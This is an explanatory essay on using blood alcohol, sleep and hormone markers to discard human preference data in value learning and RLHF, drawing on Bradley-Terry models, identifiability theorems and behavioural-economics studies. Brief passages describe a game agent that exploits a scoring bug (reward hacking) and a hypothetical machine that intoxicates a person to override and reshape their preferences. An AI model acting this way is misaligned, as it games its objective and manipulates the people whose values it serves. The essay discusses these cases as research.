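# Using Physiological Markers of Intoxication to Exclude Data When Machines Learn Human Values

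## Learning values from behaviour, and the idea of a bodily label

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what a person wants from that person's behaviour or judgements, so that the machine can act on it. People are sometimes drunk, short of sleep or on medication when they supply this evidence, and the machine learns from those records along with the rest. One proposed remedy uses a device or laboratory test to measure a physiological marker, which is a bodily quantity, such as blood alcohol concentration (BAC), hours slept or the level of a hormone, that indicates the person's state. If the marker passes a set threshold, the system discards whatever it recorded from the person at that time.

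What such a filter would remove depends on what the records are and what a machine does with them.

### Demonstrations

Engineers often write a machine's goal by hand as a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much it is worth. Hand-written goals go wrong easily. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a program that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners but never finished the course, because it had found a bug that gave it a high score for crashing round in circles.

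The alternative is to infer values from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, the data are recordings of a person acting, called demonstrations. The algorithm works out how a person would probably have acted under each of many candidate reward functions, and favours the candidates that make the recorded actions likely. For example, if a commuter takes a longer road past a park every morning, a reward function that puts some weight on greenery fits the record, while one that counts only travel time does not.

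To predict how someone with a given reward function would act, the algorithm also needs a planner, the process (rational or not) that turns a reward function into behaviour. The earliest methods searched for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, most later work instead assumes "noisy" rationality, meaning that people usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual version, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected value), where β is a constant. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and comes closer to always choosing the best option as β grows.

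A machine could copy human behaviour without learning a reward function. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* explains that some researchers want more because imitation can at best match human performance, while a machine that has learned what people care about could help them achieve it better than they could themselves. According to the discussion under the essay, this requires a good model of human mistakes. Without one, the machine treats the mistakes as goals and pursues them more capably than any human would.

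### Preference labels

Makers of language models rely heavily on a second kind of evidence, the preference label, which records that a person preferred one of two options. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset. A user asked two models who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, and the label records only that preference. Liu and colleagues explain that such comparisons are easy to collect because people can often tell which of two answers is better when they could not write an ideal one, and because qualities like tone or politeness have no single correct version.

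The standard way from labels to a reward function is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give each option a reward, r. The probability that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the rewards are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 for A raises this to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Lambert (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in practice, this means minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each choice the person made. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

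The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the labels carry no information about how much anything is worth in absolute terms. The formula is also the noisy-rational rule from the previous section, applied to two options. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes demonstrations and comparisons with this same rule. They differ mainly in the set of options, which is two items in a comparison and every possible course of action in a demonstration. An intoxicated driver and an intoxicated rater therefore pose much the same problem for the learner.

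*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the model as a local approximation and does not claim that human values are really scalar or logistic. Lambert points out that "value" means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning, but a moral or ethical principle in discussions of alignment. The rewards that machines learn from human feedback summarise what people picked, and according to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they generally have no explicit link to particular human values in the moral sense.

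### The condition of the person who answers

Preference labels come from paid raters, typically hired through data vendors, and from ordinary users who choose between two answers shown side by side in a chat product. AI systems now also produce many labels, although Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. A paid rater may make many comparisons in one sitting, and a user may choose an answer late at night after a party. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference labels like the answers in a mathematics dataset, because people make these judgements under instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure.

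Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) formalise this point in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Standard training assumes that each person, or the whole pool of raters, has one stable preference, and that every label is a noisy sample of it. They instead make the reward of an answer depend on the rater's state. The training data then contain a mixture of preferences from different states, and the learned reward function fits that mixture. Similarly, the examples in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) use the reward values that a person would plausibly report if asked while in a particular cognitive state.

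If an altered state only adds scatter to people's labels, collecting more labels averages it out, but if the state pushes choices in one direction, the shift remains. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the remaining shift as *f* times *δ*, where *f* is the share of labels that people gave in the altered state and *δ* is how far the state moves the probability of a given choice. Collecting more labels from the same mixture does not change *f* or *δ*. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a parallel case, in which raters favour answers that agree with them and the learned reward comes to favour agreement.

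Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write about distress among raters who see disturbing material. They offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no direct evidence that distress has shifted the labels behind any actual system. But the arithmetic applies to any state, including alcohol intoxication. They also note that the data usually lack direct measurements of a rater's state, which a bodily marker would provide.

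### The exclusion rule

An exclusion rule works on episodes. An episode is one stretch of recorded behaviour or judgement, such as a session of answering questions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the marker during the episode.
2. Compare the reading with a threshold chosen in advance.
3. If the reading reaches the threshold, classify the person as being in the marked state and drop the episode.
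4. Train on the episodes that remain.

For alcohol, the threshold might be a BAC of 0.08% (0.8 grams of alcohol per litre of blood), a common legal limit for driving. The learning method does not change. The Bradley-Terry formula, for instance, applies to the remaining labels as it did to the full set.

*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) presents a related idea, a system that takes annotators' mood and fatigue into account when it chooses who should label the next item. Its tests include recognising handwritten digits and detecting breast cancer, with fatigue assumed to worsen performance by 2% or 4%. Tasks like these have right answers, so a tired annotator's departures from them are errors. The analogy with learning values is difficult because a question about what someone prefers has no set of correct answers to check against.

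In earlier writing on value learning, Armstrong and Mindermann mention drug injections as one way a machine might override a person's preferences and then treat the resulting behaviour as what the person wanted.

One reason to measure the body, rather than look for signs of trouble in the answers, is that a filter based on answers can remove sincere opinions. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looks for fatigue by counting how often annotators give the same label several times in a row. The average run rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches, and agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the later batches, where long runs had also become more common. This is useful evidence about routine labelling, but someone who really holds the same opinion on eight consecutive items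 looks like someone who has stopped reading. A developer who may discard answers for looking wrong can also easily discard unwelcome ones.

Asking people about their condition is also an unreliable way to decide whose answers to keep. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Problematic Respondent Behaviors*, participants recruited through the online labour market MTurk estimated that they respond without really thinking 8.6% of the time on average. Others, asked about their fellow participants, estimated 26.8%. Either figure could be nearer the truth, since people may flatter themselves or think too little of others.

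A developer could also try to model the effect of intoxication and correct for it, but the correction has to be roughly right. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a learner that treats a systematically irrational person as merely noisy can make such poor inferences that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess. Deleting the drunk answers seems to avoid this problem, because the developer does not need to model how alcohol affected them.

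A breath reading avoids these particular problems because it does not depend on whether anyone likes the choice the person made. Two people who disagree about the choice can still agree that the reading reached 0.08%, and they can set the threshold before they see any answers. *Can we say a cat is a cat?* (2024), which covers emotion recognition from bodily signals, adds that people find such signals harder to manipulate consciously. It also reports that wearable devices often do not provide their raw data, so a developer may have to trust the manufacturer's processed figure. This is a practical problem, but an indicator that is independent of the answers is still useful.

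### Ana's hundred answers

In a hypothetical example, Ana answers 100 questions, each a choice between the same two kinds of option, A and B. She answers 80 sober and 20 at a BAC of 0.08%.

| Ana's state | Answers | Times she picks A | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| BAC of 0.08% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Both together | 100 | 62 | 62% |

In Bradley-Terry terms, Ana's sober answers give A a lead of about 0.85 over B. Her answers at 0.08% give B a lead of the same size. The formula from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accounts for the bottom row: a fifth of the answers come from a state that lowers the probability of A by 40 percentage points, so the overall share falls by 8 points, from 70% to 62%. An exclusion rule with a threshold of 0.08% drops the 20 answers and trains on the 80, which brings the share back to 70%. (What deletion does to the learned rewards is more complicated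 once there are many people and many kinds of question.)

If alcohol only made Ana careless, β would fall and her answers would drift from 70% towards 50%, but not past it. A rate of 30% means that the direction of her choices has reversed. This is a preference shift, a systematic change in what a person chooses rather than an increase in random error. With real data, one would want more than 20 answers before concluding this, because 20 flips of a fair coin give six heads or fewer about 6% of the time. This example assumes that 30% is Ana's true rate at that BAC.

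The rule moves from a breath reading straight to a deletion. On the way it passes over three separate questions.

Whether Ana is in the state is a question of measurement. The device estimates how much alcohol is in her blood, but the developer presumably cares whether she is intoxicated, so someone has to show how closely the two correspond in her case.

An alcohol reading alone can't show whether intoxication changes Ana's choices; her answers must also be compared with those she gives when sober. They do differ, but if she drinks only late in the evening and in company, the hour or the company could explain some of the difference. Another person might give the same answers at 0.08% as when sober. The rule would still delete that episode, losing some data without correcting anything.

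*Should the changed choices count?* Suppose A means staying at home and B means going out to dance. One of Ana's friends thinks that drink clouds her judgement and that she belongs at home with a book, as she mostly says when sober. Another thinks that Ana has always loved dancing and that drink quiets a shyness she would gladly lose. Both friends can accept the breath readings, all 100 answers and the fact that alcohol caused the difference, and they will still disagree about what a machine should learn from the 20. They disagree about a normative assumption, which is a premise about which behaviour expresses a person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observation alone cannot supply one.

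## Why behaviour alone does not show that a state distorted it

Armstrong and Mindermann start by assuming that the machine has the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, drunk or sober. No real system will have this much information. Further observation would add nothing, because the machine can already predict every action. But it still has to split the policy into a reward function and a planner, and there are a great many ways to do that.

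### One policy, many explanations

A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, p(R). If the machine has observed the policy π, a pair (p, R) is compatible with the observations when p(R) = π.

Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

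Suppose that Ana stays at home every evening. A machine could infer that she loves sailing and has a planner that keeps her at home whatever she loves. This explanation is absurd, but it predicts her evenings perfectly, so observing more of them will not refute it. Conversely, the theorem shows that for any planner capable of producing π, some reward function leads it to π. A developer can therefore narrow down the reward function by fixing the planner in advance. The noisy-rational rule is one way to do this, but it is the developer's assumption and does not come from the data.

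Researchers already knew of other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change which action is best, so this ambiguity is harmless. Some ambiguity arises because the machine has seen the person in too few environments, and observing more of them will remove it if the person behaves optimally. The ambiguity in Theorem 1 remains however many environments the machine observes, and it can be harmful. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm as regret, which is how far the machine's policy falls short of the best available policy under the person's true reward function. Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. They treat the result as a case of Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is" without extra assumptions.

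### Why the simplest explanation does not help

An obvious reply is that the sailing story is needlessly elaborate. Many hypotheses fit any set of data, and scientists get by well enough by preferring simple ones. To see whether this would work here, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They find three absurd explanations that are about as short as an explanation can be. In Ana's case these would be:

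- Ana wants nothing. Every action has a reward of 0, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless.
- Ana wants exactly what she does. Each action she takes has a reward of 1 and every alternative has 0, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Ana hates everything she does. Each action she takes has a reward of −1 and every alternative has 0, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

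Applying the planner to the reward function in a compatible pair gives the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. Each of these three pairs consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so it is close to the minimum length.

A sensible account of Ana must also specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, people pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Treating this as a bias requires estimating its size for each product. The policy alone does not settle such judgements, since people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and people within one culture disagree about which answers to a standard puzzle about gambles are rational.

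Simplicity doesn't even distinguish a person's values from their opposites. If we start with a sensible planner and reward function, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs back before it plans, the behaviour is identical and the program is barely longer.

These results are less secure than Theorem 1. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible account of Ana is the shortest. The results therefore apply only to languages that are "reasonable" in a sense the paper defines. The claim that a sensible account is longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture, supported mostly by qualitative arguments. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures of simplicity that count a program's running time as well as its length, and the same problem arises, though some other measure might avoid it.

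### Adding a switch

An exclusion rule uses a reading from the body as well as behaviour. An appendix to the same paper models almost this case. It adds a yes-or-no variable to every situation, and the variable's only effect is to change the person's policy. When the variable is 0, the person behaves as usual. When it is 1, a machine has interfered, perhaps with propaganda, drug injections or coercive brain surgery, and the person behaves like someone perfectly pursuing a different reward function that the machine selected.

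R is the usual reward function, and Rᵃ is the one the machine selects. The appendix describes two planners and two candidate reward functions. One planner is rational in both conditions. The other is rational when the variable is 0, but when it is 1 it produces the imposed behaviour whatever the person wants. One reward function is R in both conditions, and the other, "twisted" one equals R at 0 and Rᵃ at 1. Three of the four possible pairs fit everything the person does. The exception is the rational planner with an unchanging R, which predicts the same behaviour in both conditions.

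Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that acts on a person. Applying their model to Ana goes beyond their paper, which does not discuss breath tests or people who drink by choice. Let the variable be 1 when her BAC is at least 0.08%. For simplicity, suppose she always chooses to stay at home when sober and to go dancing at 0.08%.

| What Ana wants | How she chooses at 0.08% | Fits her behaviour? |
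|---|---|---|
| To stay at home, drunk or sober | Rationally | No |
| To stay at home when sober, to dance when drunk | Rationally | Yes |
| To stay at home, drunk or sober | Alcohol makes her go dancing, whatever she wants | Yes |
| To stay at home when sober, to dance when drunk | Alcohol makes her go dancing, which happens to be what she wants | Yes |

The breath test shows whether Ana has been drinking, but not which of the three explanations is correct, because all three predict the same choices on every evening of her life. Someone who deletes her drunk answers as distorted has already assumed that she wants to stay at home whether or not she has been drinking, and that alcohol overrides this wish. If she wants different things when she has been drinking, the deleted answers were accurate evidence of what she wanted on those evenings.

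Because the appendix defines the usual behaviour as rational, the table also leaves out an explanation that fits Ana's behaviour just as well. Perhaps she always wants to dance, chooses rationally at 0.08%, and is too shy to act on her wishes when sober. This is close to the view of the friend who thinks drinking eases a shyness Ana would gladly lose. If this explanation is correct, the developer should delete the sober answers.

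By the paper's definition, a machine overrides someone's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour has high regret by that reward function. If Ana wants to stay at home throughout, her dancing has high regret and something has overridden her wishes, but if she wants to dance when drunk, the regret is zero. The definition is therefore useful once we know what she wants, but we can't use it to find out.

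Armstrong and Mindermann also show why a mistake here could be dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine assigns a 99% probability to Ana's wishes never changing and 1% to the twisted reward function. An ordinary evening is worth 10 on either hypothesis. If the machine gets her drunk, the evening is worth 9.95 by her ordinary wishes and 100 by the twisted ones. The expected value of getting her drunk is 0.99 × 9.95 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.85, which is more than the 10 from an ordinary evening, so the machine does it. Real machines might readily find such opportunities, since they would be searching for a set of wishes that is easy to satisfy. This is a fair reason for a developer to be careful with records of drunk behaviour, but it is not evidence for or against the twisted reward function.

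### Can contradictions reveal the state?

If Ana's drunk choices contradicted one another, it would be hard to see them as the pursuit of any goal, and a developer could perhaps delete them without taking a view about dancing.

Economists' standard test for this kind of contradiction is the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). As *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) explains, a set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function, which does the same job as a reward function, could account for it. A person can like anything and still pass the test, provided that their choices do not form a cycle.

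*GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) gives an example that works with any two goods, such as bags of crisps and boxes of juice, as long as more of either is always better.

1. A person could have 2 bags and 4 boxes, but chooses 3 bags and 2 boxes. Since 2 bags and 4 boxes is better than 2 bags and 3 boxes, the person must prefer 3 bags and 2 boxes to 2 bags and 3 boxes.
2. From another menu, the same person could have 4 bags and 2 boxes, but chooses 2 bags and 3 boxes. Since 4 bags and 2 boxes is better than 3 bags and 2 boxes, the person must prefer 2 bags and 3 boxes to 3 bags and 2 boxes.

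The two conclusions contradict each other, so no utility function that increases with both goods can produce both choices.

Most people make inconsistent choices occasionally, so researchers also measure how bad the violations are. Afriat's efficiency index is 1 when there are no violations, and an index of 0.95 means the person wasted about 5% of their budget through inconsistency. Harbaugh and colleagues gave children and students 11 menus of crisps and juice. The average index was 0.93 for 7-year-olds, 0.96 for 11-year-olds and 0.94 for undergraduates. Simulated random choices scored between 0.65 and 0.75. About a third of the undergraduates, who were presumably sober, violated GARP at least once, so a rule that deleted every inconsistent record would delete many ordinary ones.

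Someone can also score high without expressing a preference at all. The researchers first tried economics faculty and graduate students as their adult comparison group. Most of them took as much as possible of one good and none of the other, and explained afterwards that they knew this would satisfy GARP. They were more worried about looking irrational than about getting the snacks they liked. The children's menus always listed the options in descending order of juice, so a participant who circled the top line of every page without reading it would have scored a perfect 1, and a very drunk rater could do the same.

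Pooling a person's drunk and sober choices does not help either. In the simplified example, Ana's choices are perfectly consistent when she is sober and also when she is at 0.08%, and they contradict each other only when someone combines the two sets. Harbaugh and colleagues warn that if preferences change over time, choices from different times cannot be used to test for rationality. The contradiction would show that something about Ana had changed, which the developer already knew, but not which half of the data to delete.

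### Drinkers, hormones and the wrong time of day

Three studies tested whether intoxication or exhaustion makes people's choices incoherent within a single session. In all three, people remained about as consistent as usual, but some of their attitudes to risk or loss changed.

In field experiments at a bar, Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro (2013), *An expected utility maximizer walks into a bar*, measured drinkers' blood alcohol concentration and tested whether their choices violated the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) or the independence axiom. The independence axiom says that mixing the same extra possibility into two gambles should not reverse someone's preference between them. People well above the legal driving limit obeyed both axioms about as often as sober people did.

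In a follow-up experiment on risk, men's willingness to take risks did not vary with blood alcohol concentration (BAC). Women were more cautious than men at low BACs, but the gap narrowed at higher ones, and the researchers estimated that it would disappear at nearly twice the legal limit.

The people in the bar decided how much to drink. If women who enjoy risks also tend to drink more, the pattern among women could appear even if alcohol changed no one's attitude to risk. The drinkers' consistency could also reflect who took part, since people who are well over the limit and still agree to join an economics experiment may be unusually clear-headed. The study is good evidence that a high BAC and consistent choices can occur together, but weaker evidence about what alcohol would do to a given person.

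In *The Impact of Menstrual Cycle Phase on Economic Choice and Rationality*, Lazzaro, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) avoided part of this problem by comparing each woman with herself. They tested 36 women at four points in the menstrual cycle, using urine tests to time ovulation and blood samples to check hormone levels. The women began at different points in the cycle so that the effects of practice would not be mistaken for effects of the cycle. The team also tested 36 men once each.

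The GARP test had 11 menus of cookies and milk, and participants received what they had chosen from one of them. In a second task, each participant started with $20 and made 100 choices about gambles, most of which carried a risk of losing money. The researchers used these choices to estimate loss aversion. A value of 2, for example, means that losing $1 matters as much as gaining $2.

| Phase | Consistency index | Loss aversion |
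|---|---|---|
| Menstruation | 0.963 | 1.73 |
| Mid-follicular | 0.980 | 1.78 |
| Ovulation | 0.967 | 1.46 |
| Luteal | 0.978 | 1.74 |

The men's consistency index was 0.976, and none of the differences in consistency was statistically significant. Loss aversion, however, was clearly lower at ovulation than in any other phase. On these averages, the women would accept a coin toss that wins $8 or loses $5 when they were ovulating, but decline it in the other three phases. They may also have minded risk less at ovulation than in the luteal phase, even when no loss was possible, but this result was borderline.

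A developer who wanted to use hormone levels as a marker would then have to decide which phase is the distorted one. The developer could pick ovulation because it differs from the other three phases. But Lazzaro and colleagues point out that many theorists regard loss aversion as irrational, and by that standard the women chose most rationally when ovulating. Keeping only the most "rational" answers would mean discarding those from the other three phases.

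The third study has the strongest design for showing cause and effect. In *Sleepiness, Choice Consistency, and Risk Preferences*, Castillo, Dickinson and Petrie (2014) used a questionnaire to find people who are most alert either in the morning or in the evening. They randomly assigned these participants to sessions at 7:30 a.m. or 10 p.m. and did not let anyone switch. Of the 202 participants, 114 came at a good time of day for them and 88 at a bad one. Those who came at a bad time reported sleeping less the night before and feeling sleepier.

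Each person made 50 decisions about how to divide tokens between two accounts, knowing that only one account, chosen at random, would pay out. An equal split carried no risk, and putting everything in one account was the riskiest choice. The consistency index was above 0.9 for 78% of the people tested at a good time and 83% of those tested at a bad time, and the two distributions did not differ significantly (p = 0.78).

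The sleepier group took somewhat more risk. The researchers estimated the sure payment each person would accept in place of a gamble, and it was higher in the sleepier group by 4.4% of the gamble's average payoff, or about 88 cents for a gamble worth $20 on average. The effect is fairly fragile. It lost statistical significance when the researchers kept only the most consistent participants, and in one check in the journal version, *Sleepiness, choice consistency, and risk preferences*, a related measure of risk-taking had a p-value of 0.062. It's reasonable to think that sleepiness shifted people's choices a little, but I would not base a correction factor on this estimate.

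Both groups also made many choices that are hard to defend. In about a third of the decisions, people put more tokens into the account where tokens cost more, although both accounts were equally likely to pay. Favouring the cheaper account would have given them the same chances of better payoffs. So people can pass GARP with a good score and still make many ordinary errors, whether or not they are sleepy.

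None of this proves that altered states leave consistency intact. With 36 women, the cycle study could easily have missed a difference of one or two hundredths in the index. Choosing between quantities of cookies and milk is easy, and someone who does so consistently might still contradict themselves about a medical treatment or a chatbot's answers. The sleepiness was mild by design, and nearly everyone in that study was between 18 and 25. The index can also overstate consistency. *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index* (Murphy and Banerjee, 2014) shows that it can equal 1 even when choices violate the axioms, and such cases made up most of the violations in three of the four studies reviewed. However, newer work on stress hormones also found no effect on consistency, in this case in prosocial choice (Lüpken, Schnitzler and Kalenscher, 2025, *No effect of glucocorticoid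 and noradrenergic activity on consistency in prosocial choice*).

A state that made people incoherent would be fairly easy for a developer to spot in their answers. The states in these studies changed people's choices in some respects but left them orderly, and a machine would get the same kind of data from someone with different values.

### Assumptions that people share

In everyday life, we can usually tell that a friend is angry, or that someone who has had six drinks does not really want to fight the bouncer. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, they conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

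Armstrong has also argued that this makes value learning impossible in theory but feasible in practice. People's models of one another agree much more than chance would predict, and he gives the example of the common belief that being drunk impairs rationality. A machine could learn which assumptions people already use and apply them to everyone, without having to derive them from first principles. If he is right, a rule that excludes data recorded while someone is drunk could be a rough version of an assumption that most people hold.

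A critic replied that this only moves the problem from Ana to her friend. We can't see how the friend works out what Ana wants, and many accounts of that process fit the friend's behaviour, just as many accounts of Ana's wishes fit her behaviour. The friend may also be wrong about Ana, and then a machine that copies the friend's assumptions will copy the error. Armstrong agreed that extracting people's assumptions is no easier than extracting their preferences, but he did not think either task was hopeless. He suggested looking not only at behaviour but also at the mental models in which people represent situations as better or worse.

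In the paper's poker example, Alice holds a very strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think his confidence means he will. Her action is the same either way. If we could read the procedure in her head and knew what its parts stood for, we could see whether she was calculating the odds from the cards or studying Bob.

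The critic thought this was the most promising approach to value learning, but doubted that neuroscience was close to making it possible. Someone would also have to decide which processes in a brain count as the person's own judgements, and whether a reflex, for instance, expresses a value. A breath test is much cruder than what Armstrong has in mind. It detects ethanol in the body but does not show how Ana is deciding.

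I think the critic is right that nobody can infer the shared assumptions from behaviour alone. But a developer can use an assumption without inferring it first. They could write down "Choices made at a BAC of 0.08% or more do not express a person's values", which people can read and argue about. That sentence, however, claims much more than people agree on. Ana's two friends may both believe that being drunk impairs rationality, and both would take away her car keys, but one of them thinks that shyness impairs Ana's rationality more.

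## What the measurements measure: exposure, concentration and impairment

A rule that discards choices made at a BAC of 0.08% or more is based on the amount of alcohol in the blood, but its supporters are probably worried about lost judgement. Distinguishing between exposure, concentration and impairment makes it easier to see how closely blood alcohol and lost judgement are related.

Exposure means that the person has taken the substance. Concentration is how much of it is in their blood at the time of the test. Impairment is a measurable loss of ability, such as slower reactions or poorer understanding. These don't always occur together. A man who has a beer at lunch has been exposed to alcohol, but by evening none is left in his blood. A heavy daily drinker may hold a sensible conversation at a blood alcohol concentration that would put an inexperienced drinker to sleep. Someone who has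 been awake for 24 hours may be badly impaired without having taken anything.

| Measurement | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| Drinking diary | Exposure, as the person remembers it |
| Blood alcohol test | Concentration |
| Breath alcohol test | Concentration, converted from air to blood |
| Alcohol sensor on the skin | Exposure fairly well, concentration roughly and late |
| Urine or saliva drug test | Exposure over the past days or weeks |
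| THC in the blood | Concentration, which in regular users partly reflects exposure days earlier |
| Hours awake, or a wearable sleep tracker | Exposure to sleep loss |
| Experimental blood test for sleep loss | Exposure to very long periods awake |
| Reaction-time test | Impairment of one ability, whatever the cause |
| Cortisol or testosterone level | Concentration, with no agreed link to impairment |

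### From drinks to blood alcohol

Alcohol passes from the stomach and gut into the blood and spreads through the water in the body. The liver then removes it at a nearly constant rate. The standard way to estimate the result is a formula that *Review of Ethanol Intoxication Sensing Technologies and Techniques* dates to work by Widmark and Tandberg in 1924:

BAC = A / (r × W) − β × t

Here A is the amount of ethanol in grams, W is body weight in kilograms, t is the number of hours since drinking began, and β is the rate at which the body removes ethanol. The factor r reflects how much of the body the ethanol spreads through. Fat contains little water, so r is lower in people with more body fat, and lower on average in women than in men. Dividing the first term by 10 converts it from grams per litre to a percentage.

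Suppose a man and a woman each drink 42 g of ethanol, about three standard American drinks, and we want their BAC two hours after they started. If β is 0.015% an hour, elimination has subtracted 0.03% from each person's BAC by then.

- The man weighs 70 kg and has an r of 0.68. The first term is 42 / (0.68 × 70) = 0.88 g/L, or 0.088%. Subtracting 0.03% leaves about 0.06%.
- The woman weighs 60 kg and has an r of 0.55. The first term is 42 / (0.55 × 60) = 1.27 g/L, or 0.127%. Subtracting 0.03% leaves about 0.10%.

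With a threshold of 0.08%, an exclusion rule would keep his answers and drop hers, although they drank the same amount.

These results use typical values of r and β, but both vary a good deal from person to person. *Theoretical and retrograde calculation of blood alcohol* (Wu and Benowitz, 2025) gives the ranges that an American forensic standards board recommends. The factor r runs from 0.58 to 0.83 for men and from 0.43 to 0.73 for women, and the removal rate β runs from 0.010% to 0.025% an hour. With these ranges, the man could be anywhere from about 0.02% to just over 0.08%, and the woman from 0.05% to 0.14%. We therefore can't be certain from the formula which side of the threshold either of them is on.

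The uncertainty grows when people drink for longer. Wu and Benowitz describe a 22-year-old factory worker who drank 144 g of ethanol over about eight hours, drove away from work and killed another driver. She gave a court an exact list of what she drank and when, but the formula still put her BAC on leaving work between 0.14% and 0.46%. The lower figure might not impair a very tolerant drinker, while the higher one would probably kill someone unused to alcohol. A breath test nearly four hours later was more informative than her drinking history. It gave 0.22%, and calculating backwards from that reading narrowed the range to 0.26–0.31%.

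Most drinking histories are imprecise. *Current approaches using remote monitoring technology in alcohol use disorder (AUD)* reports a three-month study in which skin sensors detected drinking in 92% of patients, but only 47% recalled any drinking when asked about the same period. People monitored for a drinking problem may have more reason than most to underreport, so the gap is probably smaller among ordinary raters.

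The formula also treats all the alcohol as already absorbed, which is wrong for the first part of an evening. To test two skin sensors, Brobbin, Deluca and colleagues (2023) had 32 adults in a London laboratory drink a measured dose within ten minutes (*Accuracy of transdermal alcohol monitoring devices in a laboratory setting*). The participants' breath alcohol took 53 minutes on average to peak, and the time varied widely from person to person.

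### Blood, breath and skin

A blood test measures concentration most directly, but it requires a needle and a laboratory. So a developer who collects preference labels over the internet would almost certainly use breath tests or a wearable device instead.

A breathalyser measures alcohol in exhaled air and multiplies it by a fixed ratio to estimate the amount in the blood. Sweden uses a ratio of 2100:1 for legal purposes and France uses 2000:1. A breath sample that gives 0.080% with the Swedish ratio therefore gives 0.076% with the French one, so a rule with a threshold of 0.08% would exclude the episode in Sweden but not in France.

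The true ratio differs between people and from one moment to the next, depending, for example, on how long the person breathes out and whether they are still absorbing alcohol. *Assessment of the breath alcohol concentration in emergency care patients* (Kaisdotter Andersson, Kron and colleagues, 2015) compared breath and blood alcohol in 88 patients at two Swedish hospitals. The raw breath readings underestimated blood alcohol by 26%, largely because many patients breathed out only a little. The device also measured carbon dioxide, which shows how deep in the lungs the air came from, and using this to correct the readings reduced the underestimate to 6%.

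The correction removed the average error but not the errors in individual readings. Two tests in a row on the same patient could differ by about 0.035%. The researchers considered this too small to affect medical care, which seems reasonable, but it is nearly half of 0.08% and could easily move someone across a threshold. Some of these patients were asleep or barely conscious, and the device was a prototype, so a healthy person who blows steadily into a calibrated breathalyser should get a more accurate reading. Waiting a while after the last sip also helps, because alcohol left in the mouth raises the result.

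Skin sensors need no effort from the wearer. About 1% of the alcohol people drink leaves through the skin, and a device on the wrist can detect the vapour. But the alcohol reaches the skin late, and in the London experiment readings from the two sensors peaked 67 and 88 minutes after breath alcohol did. A rater could therefore spend an hour answering questions at their drunkest while the reading was still rising, and be considerably more sober by the time it peaked. Shifting the data to remove the lag did not bring the sensors into agreement with the breathalyser. With one sensor, people with the highest breathalyser peaks tended to have lower skin peaks.

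Better software helps interpret the signal from skin sensors. In *A wearable alcohol biosensor*, Fairbairn, Han and colleagues (2025) gave wrist sensors to 100 regular drinkers for two weeks, including three laboratory sessions with measured doses, and collected 12,699 breath readings for comparison. They trained a machine-learning model on how the skin signal changes over time, using only data from before each breath reading. The model correctly identified 90% of the moments when people had alcohol in their breath and 91% of the moments when they did not. It identified about 70% of drinking episodes within the first half hour after a positive breath test.

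This is good evidence that a wrist sensor can detect drinking. The sensor was much less successful at showing whether someone who had been drinking was above or below 0.08%. Among people with some alcohol in their breath, the model correctly classified 59% of the readings at or above the threshold and 77% of those below it. If a developer had 100 drinking episodes at or above 0.08% and 100 below it, an exclusion rule with these rates would miss 41 of the first group and wrongly delete 23 of the second.

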